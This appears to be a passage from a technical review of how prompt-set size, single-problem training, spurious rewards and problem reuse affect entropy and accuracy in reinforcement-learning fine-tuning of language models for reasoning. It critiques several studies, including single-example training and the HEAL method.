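Pass@64 separates the small subsets from the full set more clearly. Training on the narrow 616 problems more than doubled the model's average accuracy but raised its Pass@64 by only 1.3 points. Its Pass@64 was lower than after full-data training on all five benchmarks, by one problem on each AIME, four on AMC 2023, ten on MATH500 and fourteen on Minerva. The four AMC problems account for over 40% of the 4.8-point difference in the average, because AMC has only 40 problems but counts as much as MATH500, which has 500. The difference is still harder to dismiss than if it had appeared on only one benchmark.

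Low entropy alone does not seem to explain this loss. The full-data run with two updates per round of sampling ended with almost the same entropy as the narrow 616 run, yet its Pass@64 was higher, at 73.21%. Either the small set reduced the policy's variety in a way that token entropy on training prompts does not capture, or the 3.6-point difference is partly noise.

### Prompt number and reuse

This experiment cannot separate the effect of having few problems from that of repeating each one many times. At a fixed batch size, training on fewer problems means either using each one more often or taking fewer steps. A smaller batch could keep both the uses per problem and the number of steps the same, but it would make each update noisier.

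The sharp drop at 616 problems might therefore occur because the policy has practically memorised how to answer each problem after a certain number of uses. If so, longer training on 1,246 problems should eventually produce the same drop, and a shorter run on 616 should avoid it. Alternatively, 616 problems might simply contain too little variety to keep the policy's outputs diverse. Entropy curves for the subset runs could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only the final values.

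### Rephrased problems and varied instructions

Few other experiments vary the prompt set and measure entropy. In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model twice, once on the 12,000 mathematics problems in MATH-12k and once on those plus 36,000 rephrased problems. Entropy fell more slowly with the larger set, both on the training problems and on competition problems used for testing. After 300 steps, they replaced the rephrased problems with similar new ones. Entropy then began to rise, and Pass@32 improved.

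At first sight, this result counts against the idea that similar problems act almost like copies of one problem. The rephrased problems covered similar subjects and required similar knowledge to the originals, yet adding them slowed the collapse. The result also suggests that reusing problems contributes to the collapse, because the replacement kept the training set the same size but supplied problems the policy had not practised.

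But Liang and colleagues note that rephrasing can change a question's meaning and make the stored answer wrong. Such errors could raise entropy by themselves, just as rewarding only nitrogen does in the noble-gas example. The experiment had no control for wrong labels, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from variety. Liang and colleagues also call training on limited problems the primary cause of entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues' full-data run makes that unlikely, since its entropy fell by two-thirds even though it used each problem only about six times.

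Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, compared training with one prompt template to training with 13 or 35, depending on the model, on the same 8,500 problems. Some templates contained instructions to reason in free form, others to reason inside special tags or to check the work explicitly. With several templates, entropy became smoother and more stable, though not simply higher, and training broke down much later.

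Their explanation resembles the gradient argument about similar prompts. Each template's gradient has a part that helps with mathematics in general and a part specific to that template. Averaging over many templates preserves the general part and partly cancels the template-specific parts, provided these point in different directions.

Lu and colleagues also gave each template its own reward for following the requested format. When they removed those rewards, the model ignored the instructions and training broke down early again, so the different wording was not enough by itself. Prompts that look different may therefore do little to preserve variety if the model can earn full reward by answering them all in the same way. This could also help explain why similarity had only a weak effect in Jin and colleagues' subsets, where every problem asks for a worked solution with a final answer, whatever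 its topic.

### Selected problems and other models

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, came closer to manipulating gradient similarity. They estimated the gradient that each training problem would produce and compared its direction with the average gradient on a set of validation problems. In each phase of training, they kept only the 10% of problems whose gradients best matched that average. Entropy was significantly lower in these runs than in runs on the full set.

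That would be expected if aligned gradients speed up narrowing, because problems that all match the same target direction are likely to match one another. But the selected sets were also ten times smaller, and their policies learned faster, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model needing 2.66 times fewer steps. Alignment, set size or faster learning could each explain the lower entropy. A random 10% of the problems, trained on the same schedule, would be the natural comparison for entropy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) likewise found much lower entropy with a few examples than with a full training set.

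Jin and colleagues tested their subsets on only one model, and accuracy results from another study suggest that the number of problems needed varies between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems, drawn at random within levels of difficulty. The number of problems barely affected the accuracy of Qwen models on mathematics and science. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

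Trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Yet the Llama models' outputs stayed more varied throughout training. Mastering a small set quickly therefore does not always go with low diversity. In another model, a drop like the one Jin and colleagues found between 1,246 and 616 problems might occur at a different dataset size or not at all.

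The mix of difficulty may also matter. *Learning from Less* (2026) trained on 100, 200 and 500 computer-generated problems. With only easy problems, training was stable at 200 and 500 but not at 100. With 100 problems of mixed difficulty, training was stable and reached about the same accuracy as with 500 easy ones. These results concern stability and accuracy, not entropy. However, problems from different branches of mathematics can still be equally easy for the policy, and Jin and colleagues did not vary this kind of similarity separately.

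## Training on a single mathematics problem

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and it reached about the same test accuracy as when trained on 1,209 problems. Token entropy rose late in the run rather than collapsing. The training setup probably accounts for much of that rise, and other researchers dispute how much the policy learned.

### The sail problem

The problem that Wang and colleagues describe most fully is about the pressure of wind on a sail, which varies jointly as the sail's area and the cube of the wind's velocity. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. Substituting the first set of values into $P = kAV^3$ gives $k = 1/256$, so the answer is $V = \sqrt[3]{2048}$, or about 12.70 miles per hour. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly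 wrong.

Before training, the model usually solved the problem correctly up to the cube root. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% were 12.8. If the checker accepted only 12.8, training began by rewarding a rare answer. The model could still learn from it, because at that rate about 40% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success.

Wang and colleagues found the problem by first training on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps. They recorded the accuracy on each problem in every epoch and ranked the problems by how much the accuracy varied, and the sail problem ranked first.

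Each batch in the single-problem run contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model generated eight rollouts per copy at a temperature of 0.6. The trainer then made eight updates from each round of sampling. The objective included a weak KL penalty, as well as a small entropy bonus because verl, the training software, applies one by default.

### Accuracy after training on one problem

The paper's best-known result, a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, came from training on a different single problem, a geometry question about a circle and a line. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. The sail problem alone raised the score to 72.8%, and the two problems together raised it to 74.8%.

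These differences are too small to rank the training sets. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which makes all the trained scores somewhat optimistic. Numerical precision also affects the scores. The untrained model scored 36.0% as downloaded, but 39.6% after the training software saved it at higher precision.

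Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately. With twelve of them, the model's best MATH500 score was between 64.0% and 74.4%. The other two almost never produced a reward, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard, but the model still reached 54.0% and 45.0% with them. Training on a problem from one branch of mathematics did not reliably help most in that branch.

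The choice of model mattered more. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Sail problem only | Four problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 49.1 |
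| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

In the first model, training on the sail problem alone produced about 95% of the gain from training on 1,209 problems. In the last three, it produced about 60% to 65%. Llama gained little from either set, and nearly all its runs began to get worse before step 200.

Training seems more stable with more problems, most clearly for the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained on a larger model's long solutions. Its accuracy fell after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on four or sixteen.

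All these scores measure single-attempt accuracy, so a loss in Pass@k like the one Jin and colleagues found with 616 similar problems could have gone unnoticed here.

### Improvement after saturation

Training accuracy on the sail problem was close to 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising after that. Wang and colleagues call this "post-saturation generalization". The table shows MATH500 results through the run. Its last column gives the share of test responses that put an answer in the LaTeX box that the prompt requests for the final answer.

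| Step | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Responses with a boxed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 59.6 |
| 20 | 53.8 | 83.6 |
| 60 | 69.8 | 97.4 |
| 500 | 70.4 | 96.6 |
| 1,300 | 72.2 | 96.6 |
| 1,860 | 74.0 | 94.2 |

Almost 90% of the improvement came in the first 60 steps. The remaining 1,800 steps added 4.2 points, or 21 problems out of 500. The six-benchmark average rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. The late gain was larger with the circle problem, at 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, so the late improvement probably isn't just noise. With 1,209 problems, training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved after step 1,000.

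Once the policy reliably solves its only problem, the reward gradient should almost vanish. Wang and colleagues argue that learning continues because the entropy bonus keeps causing occasional mistakes, which provide some gradient. The reward gradient stayed above zero after step 100, which is consistent with this explanation.

After about step 1,300, responses to the sail problem became much longer and token entropy rose. The policy began solving the problem in several styles, and on test problems it used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often. By step 1,860, after more than a million rollouts on the sail problem, its answers to that problem mixed correct working with unintelligible text in several languages.

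Answers to test problems remained readable. At step 1,860, the policy used the rational root theorem on a cubic equation, which it had not done for the same equation at step 1,300. Its MATH500 accuracy was 74.0%, the highest of the run. Entropy logged on a single training problem can therefore be a very poor guide to how the policy behaves on other problems.

The entropy bonus probably explains the gibberish. The reward depends only on the final answer, so once nearly all rollouts are correct, it does little to favor sensible working over nonsense, while the bonus keeps pushing token entropy up. A long response full of almost random tokens scores well on both if it still ends in 12.8, and only the weak KL penalty discourages it. This would mean the nonsense came from a high-entropy policy, which fits the rise in entropy over the same period.

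### What each part of the objective contributed

Wang and colleagues repeated the training run on the sail problem with some of the loss terms removed, to find out which ones mattered. The scores below are each run's best on MATH500.

| Terms in the objective | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Reward (policy loss) only | 71.8 |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4 |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
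| All of these and the default entropy bonus | 74.8 |
| The same with the bonus tripled | 73.6 |
| Reward and entropy bonus only | 75.6 |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4 |

The reward alone accounts for most of the improvement. Weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each update, made no visible difference. This distinguishes the late improvement from "grokking", in which a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later, because grokking depends strongly on regularisation such as weight decay.

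The default bonus added three or four points, depending on the comparison. Without it, accuracy hardly improved after step 150, shortly after the policy had mastered the problem. With it, the six-benchmark average rose by 2.3 points, and sampling at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6 added another 0.8. Both changes made rollouts more varied and helped in the same phase of training, which supports the idea that exploration drives the late improvement. Tripling the bonus lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, a difference too small to show that it did harm.

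Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonus makes the policy try new approaches, while the reward on the sail problem keeps this exploration in check by penalising those that lead to a wrong answer. This is a conjecture, but in training with the bonus alone, which removes that check, accuracy first rose to 63.4%, then quickly fell to zero as the output became random.

The early gain in that result is odd because the run had no reward for correct answers. Tianle Wang reproduced it with the original code in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, where the score rose from 39.8% to 63.8% at step 60. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ten steps with only the entropy bonus raised the six-benchmark average to 19.5%, slightly more than training on the sail problem with a reward. So there is no sign that Llama learned anything from the problem itself.

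Because the bonus was on by default, the late rise in entropy doesn't show how entropy naturally develops when GRPO trains on one problem. The bonus pushes entropy up directly, and it matters most when the reward gradient is weak, as it is once the model has mastered the problem. Runs without the bonus would be the right test, but Wang and colleagues compare accuracy for those runs, not entropy. The stall after step 150 fits both a policy that had become too narrow to make informative mistakes and one that had nothing more to learn from the sail problem.

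### Format correction

One objection is that training mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly. At the start of training, about 40% of the model's MATH500 responses had no boxed answer for the checker to read. Accuracy and the share of responses with a boxed answer rose together over the first 60 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested whether better formatting explained the gain by rewarding any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong. With the sail problem, this format reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4% and the six-benchmark average to 29.2%, compared with 72.8% and 35.0% for the ordinary reward. Better formatting could therefore explain about two-thirds of the gain in the six-benchmark average. It could explain a similar share with the larger training set, where the format reward produced about 60% of the gain.

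"Format" here includes finishing a response with an answer, which the model learned to do in training, as well as putting that answer in a box. Wang and colleagues also had a larger model, QwQ-32B, look for a correct answer anywhere in each response. It found one in 35.8% of the untrained model's responses, almost the same as the 36.0% that the ordinary checker accepted, so the checker was not missing correct answers. In many cases the untrained model never reached an answer, since about 40% of its responses contained repetition.

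This may also be why an entropy bonus without a reward helped. Raising the probability of unlikely tokens could break a loop and let the model reach an answer. Wang and colleagues suspect format correction too, but leave the question open.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that finishing explained 48% of the variation in reward within groups early in training. According to the paper, finishing should carry over from one prompt to others because it helps on every prompt, so its gradient adds up across a batch. The study detected no transfer of content specific to one problem. A single problem would then be enough to teach the most transferable part.

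Wang and colleagues ran two more experiments that help interpret the remaining third. In the first, they trained on the hardest step alone, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$". The average reached only 30.0%, barely above the result with the format reward, so training on the whole chain of reasoning seems to matter. In the second, they skipped training and put the sail problem, with a solution the model had written, into the prompt as an example. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 17.6% to 25.5%, well below the 35.0% from training. But it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 22.4% to 37.4%, which is 84% of the gain from training.

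### Rewards that carry no information

A more general objection is that Qwen models improve under almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with rewards of decreasing quality. Yiping Wang, the first author of the single-problem paper, and Simon Shaolei Du worked on both studies. Accuracy on MATH500 started at 49.4% and changed as follows.

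| Reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answer to one training problem | 26.0 |
| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Training on a single problem with a correct label beat training with random rewards by only 4.6 points. Shao and colleagues tried single-problem training on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the Llama and OLMo models.

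On average, a random reward gives every response an advantage of zero. The 2026 revision of the paper by Shao and colleagues attributes the fact that models still learn from such rewards to clipping, a mechanism it emphasises more than the earlier version did. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.9 and ε is 0.2. The ratio of its new probability to its old one can never reach the upper limit of 1.2, because that would need a probability of 1.08. But the ratio can fall below 0.8, and past that point penalties have no further effect, while rewards still raise the token's probability. The probability therefore drifts upwards. A token that starts at 0.1 can cross both limits, and clipping pushes it back from either side.

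Training with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code in its solutions more often, although it could not run the code. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% before training to more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were also correct far more often (60.9%) than answers without it (28.0%). When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy. The policy narrows towards what it already favours without learning which answers are right.

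The starting score was also unusually easy to improve. The project's web page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven reinforcement-learning papers, including both of these, and argue that most of them understated how well the models performed before training. They compared published scores instead of rerunning the models, so their review casts doubt on the size of the gains but does not establish the correct size.

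However, the results of single-problem training depend on which answer is rewarded. Wang and colleagues repeated the run on the sail problem with different answer keys. Rewarding the correct value, 12.7, gave 73.4% on MATH500, about the same as rewarding 12.8. A very large number that the model never produced gave 64.4%, which matches training with the entropy bonus alone. The wrong answer 4, which the model sometimes gave and could learn to repeat, gave only 57.0%, so learning to produce a wrong answer was worse than getting no reward.

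### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that many of the tests were already in the Qwen models' training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model did so for any problem.

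They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made the model worse. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence about single-problem training, where the reward is essentially correct.

The benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study differ in how much Qwen models seem to have memorised, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether memorisation explains the gains. On AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no problems from their first 60%, the sail problem raised the smaller model's accuracy from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model completed only 0.37% of problems, yet the sail problem raised the smaller model's accuracy from 8.1%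 to 29.8%. The format reward raised it to 22.1%. Verbatim recall can hardly explain the Minerva gain, although finishing and formatting answers explain much of it.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the wider dispute as unresolved. It lists clipping, memorised tests and the strength of the underlying model as competing explanations, and notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

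### Later attempts on other models and tasks

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated single-problem training for 300 steps with DAPO. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a problem chosen by Wang and colleagues' method raised its MATH500 accuracy from 40.8% to 65.2%, compared with 71.0% for the full training set. Two randomly chosen problems, each used alone, gave 58.7% and 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 32.5%, and its three single-problem runs ended between 30.3% and 33.1%. The full set raised its accuracy to 38.6%, so Llama could learn from this kind of training but needed more than one problem.

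The gap between full training and training on a single example was wider on logic puzzles. On SynLogic, a collection of 35 kinds of puzzle, full training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training on one puzzle left it between 0.8% and 2.4%. This failure was partly because a puzzle that the model never solves gives no reward gradient. When Wu, Wang and colleagues chose puzzles that the models solved occasionally, accuracy rose quickly on the training puzzle and improved on others of the same kind, but not on different kinds.

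They propose that single-problem training works when a model can already solve many of the test problems within several attempts, as measured by Pass@k. To distinguish this ability from memorisation, they tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama on a set of reasoning problems called Operation. Neither model could complete any of the problems word for word, but both had high Pass@k. Training on one logic puzzle raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to between 60.4% and 69.2%, and Llama's from 60.4% to between 69.2% and 73.6%. Random rewards also raised the scores, to 53.6% for Qwen and 69.2% for Llama, so much of this gain again did not depend on the content of the training problem.

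## Thirty-two examples in medicine, physics and code

Most experiments on small prompt sets use mathematics, where training problems are plentiful. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Zhanyu Liu, Qingguo Hu and colleagues compared training on 32 and on about 1,000 examples in medicine, physics and code, where good training problems are harder to find. They found that entropy collapses further with 32 examples, and they propose a remedy called HEAL (Hybrid-domain Entropy dynamics ALignment). With HEAL, 32 examples match or beat 1,000 in physics and code, as the paper claims, but in medicine two of the three models fall well short.

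### Entropy and reuse

The three models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-4B-Base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. Medical questions came from two collections of exam questions, MedBullets and MedXpertQA. Physics questions came from WebInstruct, a collection gathered from the web, and programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. The 32 examples in each field were a random sample.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base had clearly lower token entropy during training with 32 examples than with 1,000, both in all three fields and in mathematics, which Liu, Hu and colleagues added as a fourth. They published the curves without numerical values, so the gap is hard to compare with the one Jin and colleagues found at 616 problems. Both studies measured entropy on each run's own training prompts, so part of either gap may only reflect more training on each prompt.

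They do not explain how 32 examples fill a batch of 128 prompts. But their batch size, number of rollouts and length limits match those of Wang and colleagues, who filled each batch with copies of their chosen examples. If they did the same, each batch contained four copies of every example. Over 200 steps, the period one of their analyses covers, the policy would train on each of the 32 examples 800 times, and on each of 1,000 examples only about 26 times. The comparison therefore changes the reuse factor along with the number of prompts.

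### How HEAL works

HEAL adds prompts from a field with plenty of data, then rewards responses in the target field whose entropy follows a pattern similar to that of responses in the data-rich field.

The extra prompts come from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The model first answers each candidate question several times, and the question gets the score

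$$c = \big(1 - 2\,|\mathrm{Acc} - \tfrac12|\big)\times D$$

Here Acc is the share of correct answers, and *D* is the average entropy of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response. The first factor measures uncertainty and is 1 when the model is right half the time and 0 when it is always right or always wrong. A question with four correct answers out of eight and a *D* of 0.8 scores 0.8. One with six correct answers and a *D* of 1.2 scores only 0.6. The 384 highest-scoring questions join the 32 target examples in training.

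The second part of HEAL is an extra reward for responses to target prompts. The trainer records each response's entropy token by token. To compare two responses, it stretches the shorter sequence to the length of the longer one and uses a softmax to turn each into a set of weights. The similarity *s* is the negative of the KL divergence between the two sets of weights. The total reward for a response *y* is

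$$r(y) = r_{\text{correct}}(y) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max\limits_{\text{general}} s > \max\limits_{\text{other target}} s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So a response earns the extra point if it is closer to some response to a general prompt than to any other response to a target prompt.

Suppose three target responses each have four tokens. Response A has entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 1.1 and 0.1 nats, while every token in B and C has an entropy of 0.1. A response to a general prompt has entropies of 0.3, 0.3, 1.2 and 0.3. A's divergence is 0.118 from B and C but 0.001 from the general response, so A gets the extra point. B and C match each other exactly, so neither gets it. If A's answer is wrong and B's is correct, both get a total reward of 1.

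The softmax depends only on differences in entropy between tokens in a sequence, so adding 1 nat to every token's entropy would leave the weights unchanged. The extra reward therefore depends on how entropy varies across the sequence, not on its average. The reward can still raise the average, because a collapsed policy has almost no entropy anywhere and can produce a peak only by becoming less certain at some token.

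The extra reward also lets training on mastered prompts keep changing the policy, because a group's rewards still differ when only some of its correct rollouts earn the extra point.

### Where HEAL matches 1,000 examples

The table gives average scores on two benchmarks per field, in per cent. The plain mixture combines the 32 target examples with 384 randomly chosen CommonsenseQA questions and has no extra reward.

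| Field and model | Before training | 32 examples | 1,000 examples | Plain mixture | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.42 | 41.70 | 44.73 | 42.02 | 44.67 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-4B | 38.51 | 49.22 | 56.70 | 49.33 | 50.82 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.64 | 44.14 | 63.88 | 44.35 | 46.40 |
| Physics, Qwen3-1.7B | 27.61 | 32.30 | 36.24 | 33.94 | 37.20 |
| Physics, Qwen3-4B | 31.41 | 42.57 | 44.57 | 44.07 | 46.99 |
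| Physics, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.17 | 20.82 | 21.79 | 20.22 | 22.39 |
| Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 30.44 | 34.64 | 39.18 | 35.85 | 41.28 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 41.62 | 47.35 | 51.00 | 49.47 | 53.42 |
| Code, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 29.78 | 31.59 | 33.70 | 33.70 | 34.61 |

HEAL scored slightly higher than training on 1,000 examples in all six physics and code comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The code scores are consistent with tests of 164 and 167 problems, which would make HEAL's lead only one to five problems in each comparison. In physics, HEAL's lead with Qwen3-4B comes entirely from C-Eval, a Chinese exam suite. On WebInstruct, the source of the training questions, HEAL scored lower than training on 1,000 examples (13.82% against 15.04%). The results are good evidence that HEAL can match training on 1,000 examples in these fields, but with only one score per setting, they are not good evidence that it does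 better.

In medicine, HEAL matched training on 1,000 examples only with the smallest model. It closed about a fifth of the gap between 32 and 1,000 examples with Qwen3-4B, and about a ninth with LLaMA. Most of the remaining gap comes from MedBullets, where training on 1,000 medical examples raised LLaMA's score from 40.46% to 84.87%.

That is a remarkable score for a 3-billion-parameter model, but there are reasons to be careful with it. MedBullets has only 308 questions, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024), and Liu, Hu and colleagues used it for both training and testing. They cite *Open-Medical-R1* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) for their method of splitting the data, but that paper describes sampling 500 questions from a different exam collection. Qiu and colleagues also warn that training on MedXpertQA,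 another benchmark, risks leaking knowledge into the evaluation. If some test questions closely resemble training questions, the score for 1,000 examples is inflated and HEAL's shortfall is smaller than it appears.

### Why the plain mixture adds so little

Adding general questions at random raised entropy on the target prompts, though it stayed below the entropy on the general questions. In medicine, this improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points with any model. It lowered LLaMA's physics score by 0.6 points, and in mathematics it lowered the average score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, from 52.73% to 49.00%. The gains in code were larger, at one to two points.

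Higher entropy on the training prompts is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, although the two results may come from slightly different training setups. Liu, Hu and colleagues first showed the rise in entropy with 1,000 random general questions, while the accuracy scores come from runs with 384.

The mixture also reduces practice on the target examples, which could raise entropy by itself. If all 416 prompts appear equally often, 200 steps use each target example about 62 times instead of 800. If the trainer still makes four copies of each target example, each is used 200 times. A run on the 32 examples alone, stopped after the same number of uses per example, would show how much of the rise comes from the general questions.

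### Ablations and other entropy methods

Liu, Hu and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base to test the parts of HEAL separately and to compare HEAL with four existing ways of keeping entropy up. All the runs in the table used 32 target examples and 384 general ones.

| Method | Medicine | Physics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 42.02 | 33.94 | 35.85 |
| Selected general questions | 43.04 | 35.34 | 37.36 |
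| Random general questions and extra reward | 43.80 | 36.44 | 39.47 |
| HEAL (selection and extra reward) | 44.67 | 37.20 | 41.28 |
| Entropy bonus | 42.79 | 34.43 | 38.27 |
| 80/20 strategy | 42.47 | 36.36 | 40.08 |
| Clip-Higher | 42.59 | 34.52 | 39.18 |
| KL-Cov | 44.00 | 35.58 | 38.57 |

The extra reward adds 1.8 to 3.6 points to the plain mixture, more than the 1.0 to 1.5 points added by question selection. Selecting questions by uncertainty alone slightly lowered the medical score. The combined gain from the reward and selection exceeds the sum of their separate gains only in code, although Liu, Hu and colleagues describe the two as synergistic.

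The 80/20 strategy updates only the highest-entropy tokens, Clip-Higher leaves more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens, and KL-Cov restrains the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. All four existing methods, including the entropy bonus, beat the plain mixture in every field. However, they apparently used the same selected questions as HEAL, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Compared with that row, only KL-Cov helped in medicine, and the entropy bonus and Clip-Higher made physics slightly worse.

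The entropy bonus eventually caused an entropy explosion and incoherent text. Its coefficient was 0.001, the same as in the single-problem run that ended in multilingual gibberish. The other three methods did not prevent the collapse as well as HEAL did. But Liu, Hu and colleagues ran all four with the default settings from the papers that introduced them, whereas they chose HEAL's similarity measure after trying three on the same model. Tuning the four methods for small prompt sets might have narrowed the difference.

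It is also unclear why the extra reward works. It encourages the entropy pattern of general responses, but it also favours target responses that differ from one another and keeps mastered prompts contributing to training. Rewarding dissimilarity alone would test whether it explains the benefit. Giving the extra point at random would be another useful control, especially since Shao and colleagues found that random rewards can improve a Qwen model's accuracy.

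### Lost exploration or missing knowledge

Liu, Hu and colleagues attribute the gap between training on 32 and 1,000 examples to lost exploration. Their best evidence comes from physics and code, where HEAL closed the gap by adding the general questions and the extra reward, even though those questions contain little or no physics or programming. The models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

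The direct evidence of lost exploration is weaker. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-1.7B scored 12.57% on Pass@10 after training on 32 examples and 17.37% after training on 1,000, a difference of eight problems. Liu, Hu and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B's gap is larger at Pass@10 than at Pass@1, but its Pass@10 scores were 22.75% and 23.95%, a difference of two problems. They also found that entropy sequences became more varied under HEAL and stayed similar with 32 examples. But they measured this with the similarity function used in HEAL's reward, so the result does not establish that the policy found more varied solutions.

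Another set of runs suggests that improvement in medicine depends more on subject-specific training questions than improvement in physics or code does. Training on 10,000 general questions, with no target examples, produced at least 60% of the gain from 32 target examples in every physics and code comparison. With LLaMA, it produced slightly more than the 32 examples did. In medicine, it produced 19% to 58% of the gain. Much of what the models learned in physics and code was therefore not specific to the subject, and could include finishing and formatting answers.

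Missing knowledge can limit this kind of training. In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model on medical calculations based on patient notes. Overall accuracy rose from 9.74% to 41.26%, but accuracy on converting drug doses stayed at 7.5%. Before training, the model had found a correct answer within 12 attempts on only 3.4% of those problems, so it rarely received a reward. When the researchers first trained it on about 2,000 worked examples from across the benchmark, accuracy on dose conversion reached 75%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 80%.

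In that case, missing knowledge and failed exploration are hard to tell apart, because a model that does not know a conversion factor will almost never sample the right answer. On multiple-choice questions, however, a model can guess correctly without knowing the relevant fact, and the reward then reinforces the right choice. Training on 1,000 medical questions might therefore teach some facts by trial and error, but 32 questions would cover far fewer.

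The model may also already have the medical facts but use them unreliably. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' medical knowledge scores by training them to discard reasoning that contained false facts, without teaching them new facts. A model would then need questions on many medical topics to learn which of its medical claims are true, and commonsense questions could not replace them. This would explain why HEAL helps less in medicine.

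Entropy measurements for Qwen3-4B and LLaMA would help decide between these explanations. Liu, Hu and colleagues show entropy by field only for Qwen3-1.7B, the only model for which HEAL matched training on 1,000 medical examples. If HEAL also restored entropy in the two larger models while their accuracy stayed 6 and 17 points behind, low entropy could not be the main reason for the gap.

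## Using the same problems many times

Training on a small prompt set usually means reusing each problem many times. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) cut the number of problems and reused each one proportionally more, so that every run did the same amount of training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made 20 passes through one set of about 7,500 problems. Accuracy held up through about 20 uses of each problem in both experiments, but pass@256, which only Chen and colleagues measured, fell.

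### Accuracy with up to 100 uses

Tan and colleagues ran their reuse experiment on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with a weak KL penalty. Each run used its own random subset of a collection of about 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated that subset until the run reached a fixed total number of training prompts. The paper does not give the subset sizes. If the total equaled one pass through the collection, a reuse factor of 25 would mean 2,000 distinct problems, and a factor of 100 would mean 500.

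Tan and colleagues measure test loss, which they define as the share of 500 held-out problems that the policy gets wrong. It barely changed up to a reuse factor of 25 and rose moderately beyond that, with clear signs of overfitting at 100. They conclude that the total amount of training matters much more than the number of different problems.

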